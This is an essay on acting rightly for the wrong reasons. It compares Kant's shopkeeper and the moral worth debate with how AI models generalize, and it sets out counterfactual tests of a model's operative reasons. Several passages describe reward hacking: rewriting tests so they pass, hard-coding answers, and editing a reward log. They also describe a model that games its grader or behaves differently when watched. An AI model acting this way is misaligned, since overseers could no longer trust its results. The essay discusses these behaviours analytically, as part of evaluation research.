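# Right Action for the Wrong Reasons, and Whether It Predicts How AI Models Generalize

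## The question and the argument behind it

An agent can do the right thing for a reason that has nothing to do with why it is right. Moral philosophers have long discussed such cases in people, mostly to settle how much credit the person deserves. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) have found the same mismatch in models, and they worry that a model that answers correctly for a bad reason may stop answering correctly when circumstances change. The worry implies that anyone who finds a model to be right for the wrong reason can predict that it will fail on new kinds of input, which is not obviously true.

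The best-known human case is Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, from *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). Kant started from the duty not to overcharge an inexperienced buyer. He observed that where there is plenty of trade, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child. Customers are treated honestly, but Kant refused to infer that the shopkeeper acts from honesty, because "his own advantage required it", presumably since a reputation for cheating drives customers away. Kant also ruled out affection, since nobody supposes that the shopkeeper is so fond of his customers that he cannot bear to favour one over another. That leaves self-interest, which in this market leads to the same price as honesty does.

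Kant used the example in a theory of moral worth, the credit an agent deserves for acting rightly, though he remarked that a non-moral principle will often produce wrong acts too. Customers have a more practical interest in the dealer's motives. Suppose we add to Kant's example a traveller who does not know the local prices, leaves town tonight and will never speak to any of the regulars. An honest dealer still has a reason to charge the traveller the fixed price, but a purely self-interested one no longer does.

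The machine case is a program that classifies X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) concluded that their classifier was probably using signs of which hospital took the X-ray, as well as signs of disease. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other, so the hospital was a useful clue. But a pneumonia diagnosis is correct only if the patient's lungs are infected, whichever hospital took the X-ray. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) open *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* with this case as a famous example of "the right outputs for the wrong reasons", then ask whether language models have the same problem.

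Three terms apply to both the dealer and the classifier. The *right-making reason* is the fact that makes an action or answer correct, such as the infection. The *operative reason* is the feature or consideration on which the output causally depends, which is profit for the dealer and, at least in part, the hospital for the classifier. A *wrong reason* is an operative reason that leads to the correct action or answer without being a right-making reason. A classifier's reasons in this sense are causes of its output, and the term does not imply that the classifier deliberates.

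### How developers train and test models

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a broad review of AI capabilities and risks, describes training as a process in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. The result is a decision rule, a relationship between inputs and outputs. Developers choose the examples and the measure of success, but nobody writes or chooses the rule itself. In the pneumonia classifier, the rule was spread over nearly seven million adjustable numbers.

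To check the result, researchers usually divide their data at random before they start. They train the model on one part, the training set, and hold back another part as a test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that both sets then come from the same source and are sampled in the same way. The test inputs are therefore new to the model but similar in kind to the training data, which makes them *in-distribution*. Inputs that differ systematically from the training data are *out-of-distribution*. For an X-ray classifier, a new patient at a hospital that supplied training data is an in-distribution case, while a patient at a hospital with different machines and disease rates is out-of-distribution.

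A good score on a random split is therefore a limited achievement. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, place this kind of test at level two of five and call its test data "optimistic". At level three, the test data come from a different period, region or device. At levels four and five, people search for inputs that make the model fail, with little or no view of its inner workings at level four and full access to them at level five.

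A *language model* is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. Developers first pre-train the model on a large, varied collection, which gives it broad knowledge. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a narrower set of examples, to fit the model to a task or make it more useful in general. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely, so developers don't need to supply a correct answer for the model to copy.

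The *grader* is whatever assigns the score, which can be a program, another model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic guide for engineers, compares the three. A program that runs checks is fast and reproducible, but it may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A model with a written rubric can handle open-ended work but is less consistent. Human experts are the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive.

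Højmark and colleagues list graders at every stage of a model's life: a reward model in training, an evaluation grader in testing, and a monitor in deployment, when the system goes into real use. A grader scores either some part of the transcript (the full record of what the model wrote and did) or the outcome (the state of things at the end). The operative reason is a further fact about what caused the transcript or outcome.

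The transcript often includes a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "a sugar cube", while a model with one writes out three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compares them with the lines of the riddle and chooses coffee beans. Evaluators can therefore read a *stated reason* alongside the action, which the dealer's customers cannot do, but the stated reason may not be the operative one.

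### The argument

People who call a model right for the wrong reason usually mean it as a warning. Stating the argument behind that warning requires one more term. A *separating case* is an input on which two possible operative reasons call for different actions. The traveller is a separating case for honesty and profit.

1. Correct behaviour on the tested inputs is compatible with different operative reasons.
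2. On separating cases, a model follows its operative reason.
3. Deployment contains separating cases.
4. Evaluators can identify the operative reason beforehand.

Therefore a wrong reason, once found, predicts failure.

Some common definitions would make this conclusion true automatically. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. Biecek and Samek describe models that are right for the wrong reason as relying on spurious patterns rather than "genuine, generalizable features". Both definitions include failure on new inputs, so no experiment could count against the argument. It is better to define a *spurious feature* as one that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not make it correct, and a *shortcut* as a decision rule built on such a feature. Experiments can then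 test whether shortcuts fail, and how often.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate Premise 1 with a toy problem, sorting pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A model could sort by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. Each rule gives the right answer on the training pictures and on any test set of the same kind, so a good score doesn't show which one the model uses. Randomizing the positions would expose a model that sorts by position, and shuffling the sizes would expose one that counts pixels.

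Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, set up the same ambiguity for language models. They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with the note "Reward: 5" beside the correct option and "Reward: 0" beside every other. Asked what 2 + 2 is, a model can add, or it can pick the option marked "Reward: 5". Every answer in the training data is correct, so solving the task and following the note fit the data equally well. Højmark and colleagues describe two models that are harder to tell apart, because the difference lies in how they respond to the grader itself. One does what its developers intend, the other does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, and the two can look identical as long as they are being graded.

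Premise 2 assumes that a model's output will depend on the same thing when the inputs are of a different kind. This doesn't follow from defining the operative reason as whatever the output depends on, because evaluators establish that dependence only for the inputs they test. The dealer charges fair prices for profit in his own town, but he may not act for profit when the traveller walks in. He may have charged the fixed price for so long that he does it without thinking, or the chance to cheat may not occur to him. Likewise, a model's output may depend on several features at once, or on different features in different contexts.

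Premise 3 concerns the world the model works in. If every customer is a regular, the self-interested dealer never cheats anyone, so his motive makes no difference to how he treats them.

A little notation shows how premises 2 and 3 combine. Write r(x) for the correct output on an input x, and w(x) for the output that the wrong reason recommends. The separating cases are the inputs for which w(x) ≠ r(x). Let p be their share of all the inputs in deployment, and let q be the share of separating cases on which the model does follow the wrong reason. Then

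errors due to the wrong reason = p × q.

Read strictly, premise 2 sets q at 1, and premise 3 requires only that p be above 0. If 4 in every 100 inputs are separating cases and q is 1, the wrong reason causes four errors per 100 inputs. If q is a quarter, it causes one. If p is 0, it causes none, however strongly the model relies on it. So "predicts failure" can mean anything from rare errors to widespread failure, and someone who knows only that a model has a wrong reason can't tell which to expect.

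The tested inputs may also contain some separating cases. In the star and moon problem, position is a perfect guide, but a hospital is an imperfect guide to pneumonia because some patients at the hospital with few cases have the disease. A model that relied only on the hospital would get those patients wrong in an ordinary test, and these mistakes would look like any others. For imperfect clues like this, the useful version of premise 3 is that separating cases are more common in deployment than in the test.

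The important word in premise 4 is "beforehand". After a model has failed, it is easy to name the feature that led it astray, but by then it is too late to prevent the failure. Premises 2 and 3 are enough for the failure to happen, and premise 4 allows someone to forecast it. If evaluators know the operative reason in advance, the forecast can be quite specific, because w(x) gives both the wrong answer and the place where it will occur. For example, the dealer will overcharge strangers who are passing through, and a model that follows Jia and Wu's note will choose whichever option carries the 5, even when that option is plainly false. To be useful, the argument has to produce forecasts more specific than a general warning that accuracy may drop on unfamiliar data, since that warning requires no knowledge of reasons.

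### The converse claim

People easily go on to infer that if a wrong reason predicts failure, a right reason predicts success. Højmark and colleagues express a cautious form of this hope when they write that generalization, meaning performance on inputs unlike those in training, "would likely be better" if a model did the right things for the right reasons. This claim is comparative, so it doesn't imply that the model would do well.

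The converse does not follow from the four premises, which concern only models with wrong reasons. A right reason can still lead to a wrong action. An honest dealer can overcharge the traveller because he misreads the scales. A classifier that relied only on signs of infection could still miss pneumonia on films from an unfamiliar machine if the same signs looked different there. To conclude that a model with a right reason will succeed on a new input, one must also assume that it can still recognise the right-making feature, that it has the skill to act on it, and that no consideration that had no effect during testing overrides it. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the model's reason on the tested inputs was exactly what its developers hoped for.

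Evidence that a model does the right thing for a wrong reason can justify holding it back or testing it further. A developer who wants to release a model needs something closer to assurance that it has no such reason. A search that finds none does not provide this, because it may have missed one.

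## What counts as a model's reason, and when it is the wrong one

Evaluators looking for a wrong reason need to know what would count as one. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this, because people use "reason" to mean what justifies an action, what caused it, or how the agent explains it afterwards.

### Three senses of "reason"

Philosophers draw similar distinctions for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to count in its favour and acts on. In one example, a government taxes sugary drinks, which may help reduce child obesity. That may be why the government introduces the tax, but it might instead want to benefit members who have invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks. The tax would be just as good an idea, but the government's motivating reason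 would be different.

There are also explanatory reasons, which explain an action without necessarily justifying or motivating it. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into believing that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so nothing justifies the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, and the fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains the killing.

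A right-making reason is the normative reason, or set of reasons, that makes an action correct after all the reasons for and against it are weighed. Normative reasons can conflict. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even if the embarrassment it would cause someone is a stronger reason not to. Which facts count as right-making reasons depends on the standard for the task. If a bank aims to lend to people who can afford the repayments, the right-making reason for approving an application is that the applicant can afford them.

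An operative reason is closer to an explanatory reason. It is a feature of the input as the model receives it. If a clerk enters the wrong postcode, the output depends on the postcode entered, much as Othello acted on his belief in an affair that never took place.

A stated reason is a feature that the model's explanation or chain of thought presents as having influenced the answer. Leaving a feature out can also imply that it had no influence. For example, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) points out that an explanation that cites only the personal traits of two job candidates implies that their genders had no influence.

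### Measuring the operative reason

To find an operative reason, evaluators can alter one feature of the input, hold everything else fixed and see whether the model's behaviour changes:

effect of F = P(a | x) − P(a | x′)

Here P(a | x) is the probability that the model takes action a on input x, and x′ is the same input with feature F altered. F is an operative reason for the action on that input if the effect is clearly above zero. A negative effect means F made the action less likely.

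Imagine a bank whose model receives only an applicant's postcode, north or south, and income, which is either enough to cover the repayments or too low. The model approves applications with these probabilities:

| | Income enough | Income too low |
|---|---|---|
| North | 95% | 85% |
| South | 15% | 5% |

An applicant from the north earns enough that approval is the correct decision, and the model has a 95% chance of approving her. If we change her postcode to a southern one and keep her income the same, that chance falls by 80 points, to 15%. If we keep her original postcode and lower her income instead, it falls by only 10 points, to 85%. Income is an operative reason, but a weak one, and the model approves her mostly because of her address.

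An ordinary test would not reveal much of this. Suppose half of all applicants earn enough, 95% of those who do live in the north, and 95% of the rest live in the south. The model then makes the correct decision 91% of the time overall, but only 15% of the time for the 5% of applicants who earn enough but live in the south, or who earn too little but live in the north.

Matton and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They asked it whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the younger candidate 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30% of the time, a drop of 44 percentage points. The model's explanations often mentioned age, traits and skills but never gender, so gender was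 an operative but unstated reason.

The result of such a test depends on what the evaluator changes the feature to. Switching the applicant to another wealthy postcode might make no difference to the bank's model. Matton and colleagues address this by averaging over all the alternative values, though an average can hide a strong dependence. If there were ten other postcodes and the model treated eight of them like the applicant's own, an 80-point effect for each of the other two would average out to 16 points. They also replace the simple difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It detects shifts among several possible answers but doesn't show which answer became more likely.

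Holding everything else fixed is also a choice. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) measures effects as differences in predicted probability, but lets each change spread to whatever it would influence. Suppose the loan form also lists the value of the applicant's home, which depends partly on the postcode, and the model uses only the home's value. Changing the postcode has no effect if everything else is held fixed, but it may have a large effect if the home's value falls as a result. The second measure is the one to use for estimating how people in the south would fare, but the first is better for identifying the operative reason because it correctly shows that the model ignores the postcode.

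### Three hard cases

The formula is unreliable when two reasons are each sufficient alone. Suppose another model approves anyone who has either a northern postcode or enough income. If an applicant has both, changing either one alone makes no difference, because the other is still enough to get her the loan. Both effects are therefore zero, even though the model approved her for at least one of these reasons.

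We can fix this by changing features in combination. If we change both her income and her postcode, the model refuses her, and once her income is too low, the postcode has its full effect. When changing one feature alone has no effect, that shows only that the action did not depend on that feature while the others stayed as they were.

A model that requires both a northern postcode and enough income would treat northerners with enough income and southerners without it the same way as this model does. But this model, which accepts either one, will lend to northerners who can't repay, while the model that requires both will turn away southerners who can. Both rely partly on postcode, so knowing that about a model isn't enough to predict which error it will make.

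A reason may also operate only in some contexts. If a model uses the postcode only for very large loans, which make up one application in twenty, an 80-point effect on those loans averages out to 4 points across all applications. A claim about a model's operative reason therefore applies to a particular range of inputs, and evaluators should say which range they tested.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what will drive the decisions of advanced AI, distinguishes two kinds of motivation that look alike here. A motivation is *sparse* if the model always has it but can act on it only in some contexts, and *context-dependent* if the model has it only in some contexts. In the bank example, a model with a sparse motivation would use postcodes whenever it had them, but only a few forms would include them. A model with a context-dependent motivation would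 use postcodes only for very large loans. If the bank adds a postcode box to every form, the first model's errors will spread, but the second's will not.

The hardest case is a wrong reason that reliably indicates the right one. If nobody from the south in the bank's files earns enough, evaluators can write an application from someone who does. But other signs are harder to separate from what they indicate, and it isn't always obvious which signs are wrong reasons. An X-ray classifier has access only to an image, not to the infection itself. A cloudy patch on the lung is a sign of pneumonia, but traces of a particular hospital were also a sign of it in the data that Zech and colleagues used.

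We can judge whether a sign is the right kind by asking whether it would change if the right-making fact were different in the case at hand. This is better than asking whether the sign remains reliable elsewhere, which would make failure on new inputs part of the definition of a wrong reason. If this patient's lungs were healthy, the image would not show the cloudy patch, but it would still show traces of the hospital. A postcode falls in between, since an applicant who loses her job today has the same address tomorrow but may have to move within a year.

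Reliability can also depend on what the model is able to do. The behavioral selection model gives the example of a model that aims to increase the reward recorded in a log file. If the best way to do that is to write code that passes the tests, the model behaves like one that aims to pass them. Once it can edit the file directly, the same task becomes a separating case, because the two aims now lead to different actions.

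### Luck, overfitting, reward hacking and deception

A model that guesses at random on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time by luck. It has no operative reason for its choice, because no change to the question would alter its probability of choosing each option. The bank's first model does have an operative reason, and given where people live, its 91% accuracy is not due to luck.

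A model *overfits* when it learns accidents of its training examples, and it then usually scores much lower on held-out data of the same kind than on those examples. A model that relies on postcodes may not show this drop, since the pattern also holds for new applicants from the same city. A model can also overfit while using the right reason. For example, it might look only at income but refuse everyone who earns between 31,000 and 32,000 because two borrowers in that range defaulted in the training data.

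A model that hacks its reward may score well although its work is bad. If a coding model rewrites the tests so that they always pass and leaves the program broken, it has not acted rightly at all. A model can also act rightly for a wrong reason without reward hacking, for example by writing a correct program only because it predicts that its grader will run it.

A hack may come from the motive that developers intended. The behavioral selection model describes an AI that receives a low score for not hard-coding the answer to a faulty test. Training might teach the AI to want hard-coded answers, or it might leave the AI trying to do what its developers want but falsely believing that they want hard-coded answers. If the developers convinced the AI that they don't, only the second kind would have a reason to stop.

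Deception requires more than a misleading output. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone. The bank's model produces no explanations, and nobody would call it deceptive for relying on postcodes. GPT-3.5's silence about gender was misleading, but it doesn't by itself show that the model represented gender as its reason and concealed it. A model can also deceive while acting for the right reason. It might refuse a loan because the applicant can't afford it, then tell him that the bank has run out of money to lend, to spare his feelings.

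### Does a model act for reasons at all?

Everything so far has treated a model's reasons as causes of its output. Many philosophers think that acting for a reason takes more than that. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) summarises an argument by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, which he considers unsound. They argue that deploying autonomous weapons would be impermissible even if the weapons could make moral decisions as well as humans do, because the weapons cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They say the weapons lack the relevant attitude. To take something as a reason, an agent has to believe that it counts in favour of the action, or at least find it salient when thinking about what to do.

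We can't use this argument to predict when a machine will fail, whatever its merits as ethics, because its premise is that the machine decides as well as a person. To predict failure, we would have to add that agents without judgment or concern do worse in unfamiliar situations. That may be true, but it is a claim about performance and needs separate evidence.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that because real soldiers do not always act ideally, it may be better to deploy weapons that cannot act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably act for the right one. If acting for a reason requires an attitude, such weapons have no wrong reasons. But a weapon could still select targets by the colour of their clothing, and it would then also target civilians wearing that colour. That is a wrong reason in the causal sense, whether or not the weapon has attitudes.

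People can deny that models are moral agents and still accept this usage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) denies that language models are suitable subjects of moral responsibility, but accepts that people can evaluate their outputs by moral norms. Both positions are compatible with asking what the outputs depend on.

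*Against Coercion* (2026) sets a lower standard. It holds that current language models arguably show some *reasons-responsiveness*, and that a weak form is enough. In the weak form, the agent must be able to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and act on it, in at least one alternative scenario. Like the formula, this test concerns what would happen if the situation were different. But one such scenario is far too little to base a forecast on, since a loan model that responded to income in one case out of a thousand would meet the standard.

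Interpretationists don't require any particular attitude or mechanism behind the behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs in the full sense if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Freire and colleagues recount his example of a chess program. Supposing that the program wants to protect its queen is often a more practical way to predict its next move than tracing its computations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He means that a model's behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires, and he leaves open whether these are genuine mental states.

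This approach suits prediction, but it changes the argument about wrong reasons. If having a reason is just being disposed to behave in a certain way, in imagined cases as well as actual ones, then premise 2, that a model follows its operative reason on separating cases, is true by definition. But premise 4, that evaluators can identify the reason beforehand, becomes harder to defend, because they can't be sure of the reason without already knowing what the model would do on those cases. The formula avoids this difficulty because it defines the reason only for the tested inputs.

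Evaluators can also interpret a model's behaviour too freely. The behavioral selection model notes that its own definition of a motivation can fit any behaviour, because one can suppose that in each context the AI is motivated to do exactly what it does there. Such a description can't predict what the AI will do in a new context. An ascribed reason is useful for forecasting only if it covers more cases than the ones that suggested it, and if evaluators commit to it before they see the next result.

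Goldstein and Levinstein take a stricter approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examining both the model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. But finding a representation is not enough to identify an operative reason because, as Freire and colleagues point out, researchers may be able to read information from a model's internal state that the model does not use. They contrast this with a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game, which developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed.

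In the behavioral selection model, a *cognitive pattern* is a computation within an AI that influences its actions. For example, a robot might have a pattern that triggers a grabbing movement whenever rubbish is near the centre of its view. Several patterns can compete to influence the same action, and training strengthens some and weakens others. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. According to the essay, describing an AI in terms of motivations is only a way of modelling its behaviour and doesn't imply that the AI contains a distinct mechanism for each one.

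The essay suggests measuring a pattern's influence by disabling it, for instance by setting some of the model's weights to zero, and comparing the resulting action probabilities with the original ones:

influence = KL(P without the pattern ‖ P with the pattern)

This measure uses KL divergence, as Matton and colleagues do, but it requires editing the model rather than the input. The essay offers it only as an illustration, since it isn't clear that switching off a set of weights removes anything meaningful. The measure also has the same problem as before with reasons that are each sufficient alone. If one pattern responds to postcode, another responds to income, and either is enough for approval, disabling one changes nothing for an applicant who qualifies on both.

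Treating reasons as cognitive patterns is useful for prediction because it allows a model to have a right reason and a wrong one at the same time. Evaluators would then need to establish by experiment which pattern prevails when the two favour different actions, and in which contexts each becomes active. A pattern that had no influence on any tested input may still influence the model on others.

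## Moral worth and whether good motives make right action reliable

Kant objected to motives like the shopkeeper's partly because they are unreliable. In the preface to the same book, he wrote that when an action conforms with the moral law but isn't done for the sake of that law, the conformity is "only very contingent and precarious". He thought a non-moral motive would sometimes lead to right actions but would often lead to wrong ones. *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (Isserow, 2019) begins from this passage, which many others in the debate also quote.

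The passage reads like a prediction, but philosophers have mostly used it to explain why the shopkeeper deserves no credit. What earns a person credit for acting rightly may not also make her likely to act rightly next time.

Moral worth is the credit due to someone for acting rightly, and it comes in degrees. *Moral Worth* (Arpaly, 2002) distinguishes this credit from whether the action is a good thing to do. Suppose two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant advised it. The donations are equally desirable, but the donors don't deserve the same praise. Kant drew this distinction, and so did John Stuart Mill, who judged actions by their effects on happiness. Mill held that a motive can greatly change our estimate of a person but makes no difference to whether she acted rightly.

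Almost everyone in the debate agrees that an action has no moral worth if it is right only by accident. If you fall from a balcony and land on a passer-by, she saves you by accident in the ordinary sense. But a deliberate action can also be right by accident. Suppose she catches you on purpose because you owe her money. Isserow points out that, given her motive, it is still an accident that she did the right thing. The two main accounts of moral worth disagree about which motive would rule out this kind of accident.

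### Acting from duty and acting for right-making reasons

On the *duty account*, which descends from Kant, the agent must act because the action is right. Barbara Herman, a leading modern defender of the account, argued that a moral motive must give a person an interest in the rightness of her action, and that kindness does not. In Isserow's version of Herman's best-known example, a passer-by sees an artist struggling to lift her painting outside a museum and hurries to help. Helping is right, but according to Herman the same desire to help would have led the passer-by to help an art thief just as quickly.

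Paulina Sliwa makes a similar point with the example of Jean, whose friend has missed her bus and will be late for an important meeting. Jean drives her there to spare her a great embarrassment, which is also what makes driving her the right thing to do. But suppose Jean could have spared her friend embarrassment only by killing the friend's ex-boyfriend. Sliwa argues that if sparing her friend embarrassment is Jean's only motive, it is a fluke that Jean did something right. For Sliwa, a right action has moral worth if and only if the agent acts from a concern to do what is right and from knowledge that the action is right.

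Zoë Johnson King drops the knowledge requirement. On her account, which Tal and Tierney (2023) discuss alongside Sliwa's in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, the agent must do the right thing deliberately, by trying to do what she believes is right and succeeding. One reason for the change, Singh explains in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, is that people sometimes try to do the right thing when they are unlikely to succeed. Someone who throws a rope to a drowning man in a high wind may not know that she is saving him until he catches it, but she can still deserve credit for saving him.

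Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend the rival *right-making-features account*. The agent must act for the reasons that make the action right, but she needn't think of them as what makes it right. Jean deserves credit for the lift if she gave it to spare her friend embarrassment and sparing her that is what made it right.

The standard example comes from Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy in the American South before the Civil War, befriends Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows regards helping a slave escape as theft, and it never occurs to him to doubt it. He decides to turn Jim in, can't do it when the chance comes, and concludes that he is a bad boy. On the duty account he earns no credit, at least if he has no inkling that he is doing right. Arpaly thinks whether he earns credit depends on why he couldn't turn Jim in. If he is merely squeamish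 and can't bear to see a man in chains, he has done something good by accident. But she favours a reading in which Huck has repeatedly noticed, without reflecting on it, that Jim is a person like himself. On that reading, Huck can't turn Jim in because Jim is a person, which is also why helping him is right.

These two versions of Huck act alike when the slave catchers come, but they might differ in other situations. The squeamish one might sign a paper sending Jim back to his owner, as long as he didn't have to watch.

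A sincere wish to do right can be just as unreliable. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing is not generally immoral but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Arpaly denies him credit because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong. Ron's wish to do right would not stop him from killing someone who isn't Jewish.

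Defenders of the right-making-features account usually add that the agent must care about the right-making feature for its own sake. Howard (2021), in *One Desire Too Many*, shows why naming the fact that moved someone isn't enough. Two people may go to Wrigley Field because the Chicago Cubs are playing there, one to see them win and the other to see them lose. Similarly, the fact that someone is hurt can move a selfish person to help, because helping will bring praise. To predict what such people will do next, an observer has to know what they wanted as well as what they were responding to.

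Singh thinks that both accounts still give credit for accidents. In one of his examples, Anna can tell her friend a painful truth or lie to spare her feelings. Anna cares deeply about the truth and not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without deliberating. The balance of moral reasons does favour telling it, and she has acted for a right-making reason, but that balance played no part in her decision. In another example, Simon helps a friend move house because it is the right thing to do, but he believes that doing right means benefiting one's friends and harming one's enemies. Singh denies credit to both of them. Neither seems likely to act rightly in a reliable way, because Anna would tell a hurtful truth even when the reasons favoured lying, and Simon would think it right to harm an enemy.

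Singh's own account combines the two motives. The agent must act for moral reasons strong enough to make the action right, and these reasons must move her because she takes them to be strong enough. Concern for rightness then guides her choice of reasons, as it would have guided Anna to weigh her friend's feelings. On this account, Huck earns credit only if he tacitly takes Jim's personhood to matter morally. Singh thinks the more natural reading of the novel is that he does, because otherwise it would be a mystery why Jim's personhood moves him at all.

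Tal and Tierney also conclude that both kinds of motive can affect moral worth, but they argue from cases of blame. They observe that neither camp is persuaded by the other's examples, and that nearly all of these examples are of right actions. They therefore examine the blame that people deserve for wrong actions, which they call *moral counterworth*. Following Susan Wolf, they suggest that our intuitions about blame may be better developed than our intuitions about praise, because undeserved blame wrongs someone while undeserved praise is usually harmless.

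### Isserow's dilemma

Herman and Sliwa object to kindness because of what it might lead to in other circumstances. Yet philosophers on both sides tend to say that the praise a person deserves doesn't depend on what she would have done in other circumstances. Markovits gives the example of a dog lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers, but who would have saved her dog instead if it had also been in danger. Saving the dog would have been wrong, but that seems a poor reason to withhold praise for the rescue she carried out.

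Isserow argues that these commitments don't fit together. Her dilemma has three premises:

1. A right action has moral worth only if it is no accident that the agent acted rightly.
2. Only the motives that actually led the agent to act bear on whether her action has moral worth. What she would have done in other circumstances does not.
3. It is no accident that she acted rightly only if, given her motives, she would still have acted rightly had circumstances differed.

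She calls premise 1 the non-accidentality constraint and premise 2 the pertinence constraint. Premise 3 requires *counterfactual robustness*, meaning that the agent would still have acted rightly in different circumstances. Premises 1 and 3 together make an action's worth depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Premise 2 rules this out, so the three premises cannot all be true.

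A defender of the right-making-features account can keep premise 2, but must then answer the examples of the art thief and the ex-boyfriend. Isserow thinks these examples are slightly unfair, because very few people have desires as indiscriminate as the objection requires. Someone who would gladly help a friend set up a new computer would not gladly help her set off a nuclear bomb. Still, the motive by itself gives no assurance of right action. One could require that assurance by crediting only people who respond well to moral reasons in general. Jean would then get credit if she were disposed to help her friend only when nobody else would come to serious harm. But this makes her credit depend on how she would behave in situations she never faced, contrary to premise 2.

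The duty account has the same problem if the motive of duty is just a desire to do what is right. Thomas Hurka pointed out that someone with this desire may also help the art thief, because she falsely believes that duties to help others take priority over duties to respect property. Sliwa's knowledge requirement would solve this problem, because if a person knows that an action is right, then it is right and she could not easily have been mistaken about it. She also actually has this knowledge, so the requirement appears to respect premise 2 while providing the stability that premise 3 requires.

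Isserow replies that Sliwa's knowledge requirement is too demanding. In Isserow's example, John sees a child drowning in the ocean. He ought to save her, but he isn't sure of this because he wonders whether it would violate duties he has to himself. He is justifiably slightly more confident that he should go in than that he shouldn't, and he brings the child back. He didn't know that he should save her, so on Sliwa's account his rescue has no moral worth.

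Sliwa can soften some verdicts of this kind by dividing the action into parts. In one of her examples, Peter does his best to choose a good charity, but the one he gives to makes a famine worse. He deserves no praise for giving to that charity, but he may deserve it for giving away part of his income and for following expert advice. This doesn't help with John, because it would be strange to praise him for scanning the water and swimming towards the child but not for saving her. Isserow also wants the concept of moral worth to apply to children and to people trying to make up for a bad past, many of whom can do a good thing for a good reason without much moral insight.

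Even if Sliwa is right about credit, her requirement supports only a narrow prediction. If Jean knows that giving this lift is right, she could not easily have been wrong about that. Her knowledge doesn't guarantee that she will judge a harder question correctly next week, or that her concern to do right will be strong enough when doing right takes more than a drive across town.

### Competence instead of robustness

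Isserow gives up premise 3. She imagines two conversations after a woman dives into dangerous rapids to save her pet poodle. In one, a bystander refuses to praise the woman because she would not have jumped in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane. That may well be true, but it seems irrelevant. In the other, the bystander says that she would not have jumped in if nobody had been watching. If that is true, she no longer seems to deserve the praise.

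Isserow argues that the remark about the audience matters only as evidence of the rescuer's actual motive. It suggests that she wanted acclaim and that the poodle's need for help played no part in her decision. That motive would deprive the rescue of moral worth even if nobody ever asked what she would have done alone. The remark about the Great Dane gives no reason to doubt that she cared about the poodle.

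This evidence helps us predict what the rescuer will do, even if we don't care whether she deserves praise. Once we know that she wanted acclaim, we can expect her to be more likely to jump in on a crowded beach than on an empty one. But not every failure to jump in shows a bad motive. A heavier dog is presumably harder and more dangerous to pull out, which might deter even someone who cares a great deal about dogs. An audience doesn't affect whether the dog needs saving, so we learn much more about the rescuer's reasons if she stays ashore once the audience has left.

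Isserow argues that a morally relevant motive is not enough to give an action moral worth. In one example, Cara very much wants to do her duty but has no idea whether she has a duty to give to famine relief, so she flips a coin, with tails for yes, and obeys the result without further thought. The coin lands tails and she donates, which is in fact the right thing to do. Her motive is good, but she does the right thing by luck.

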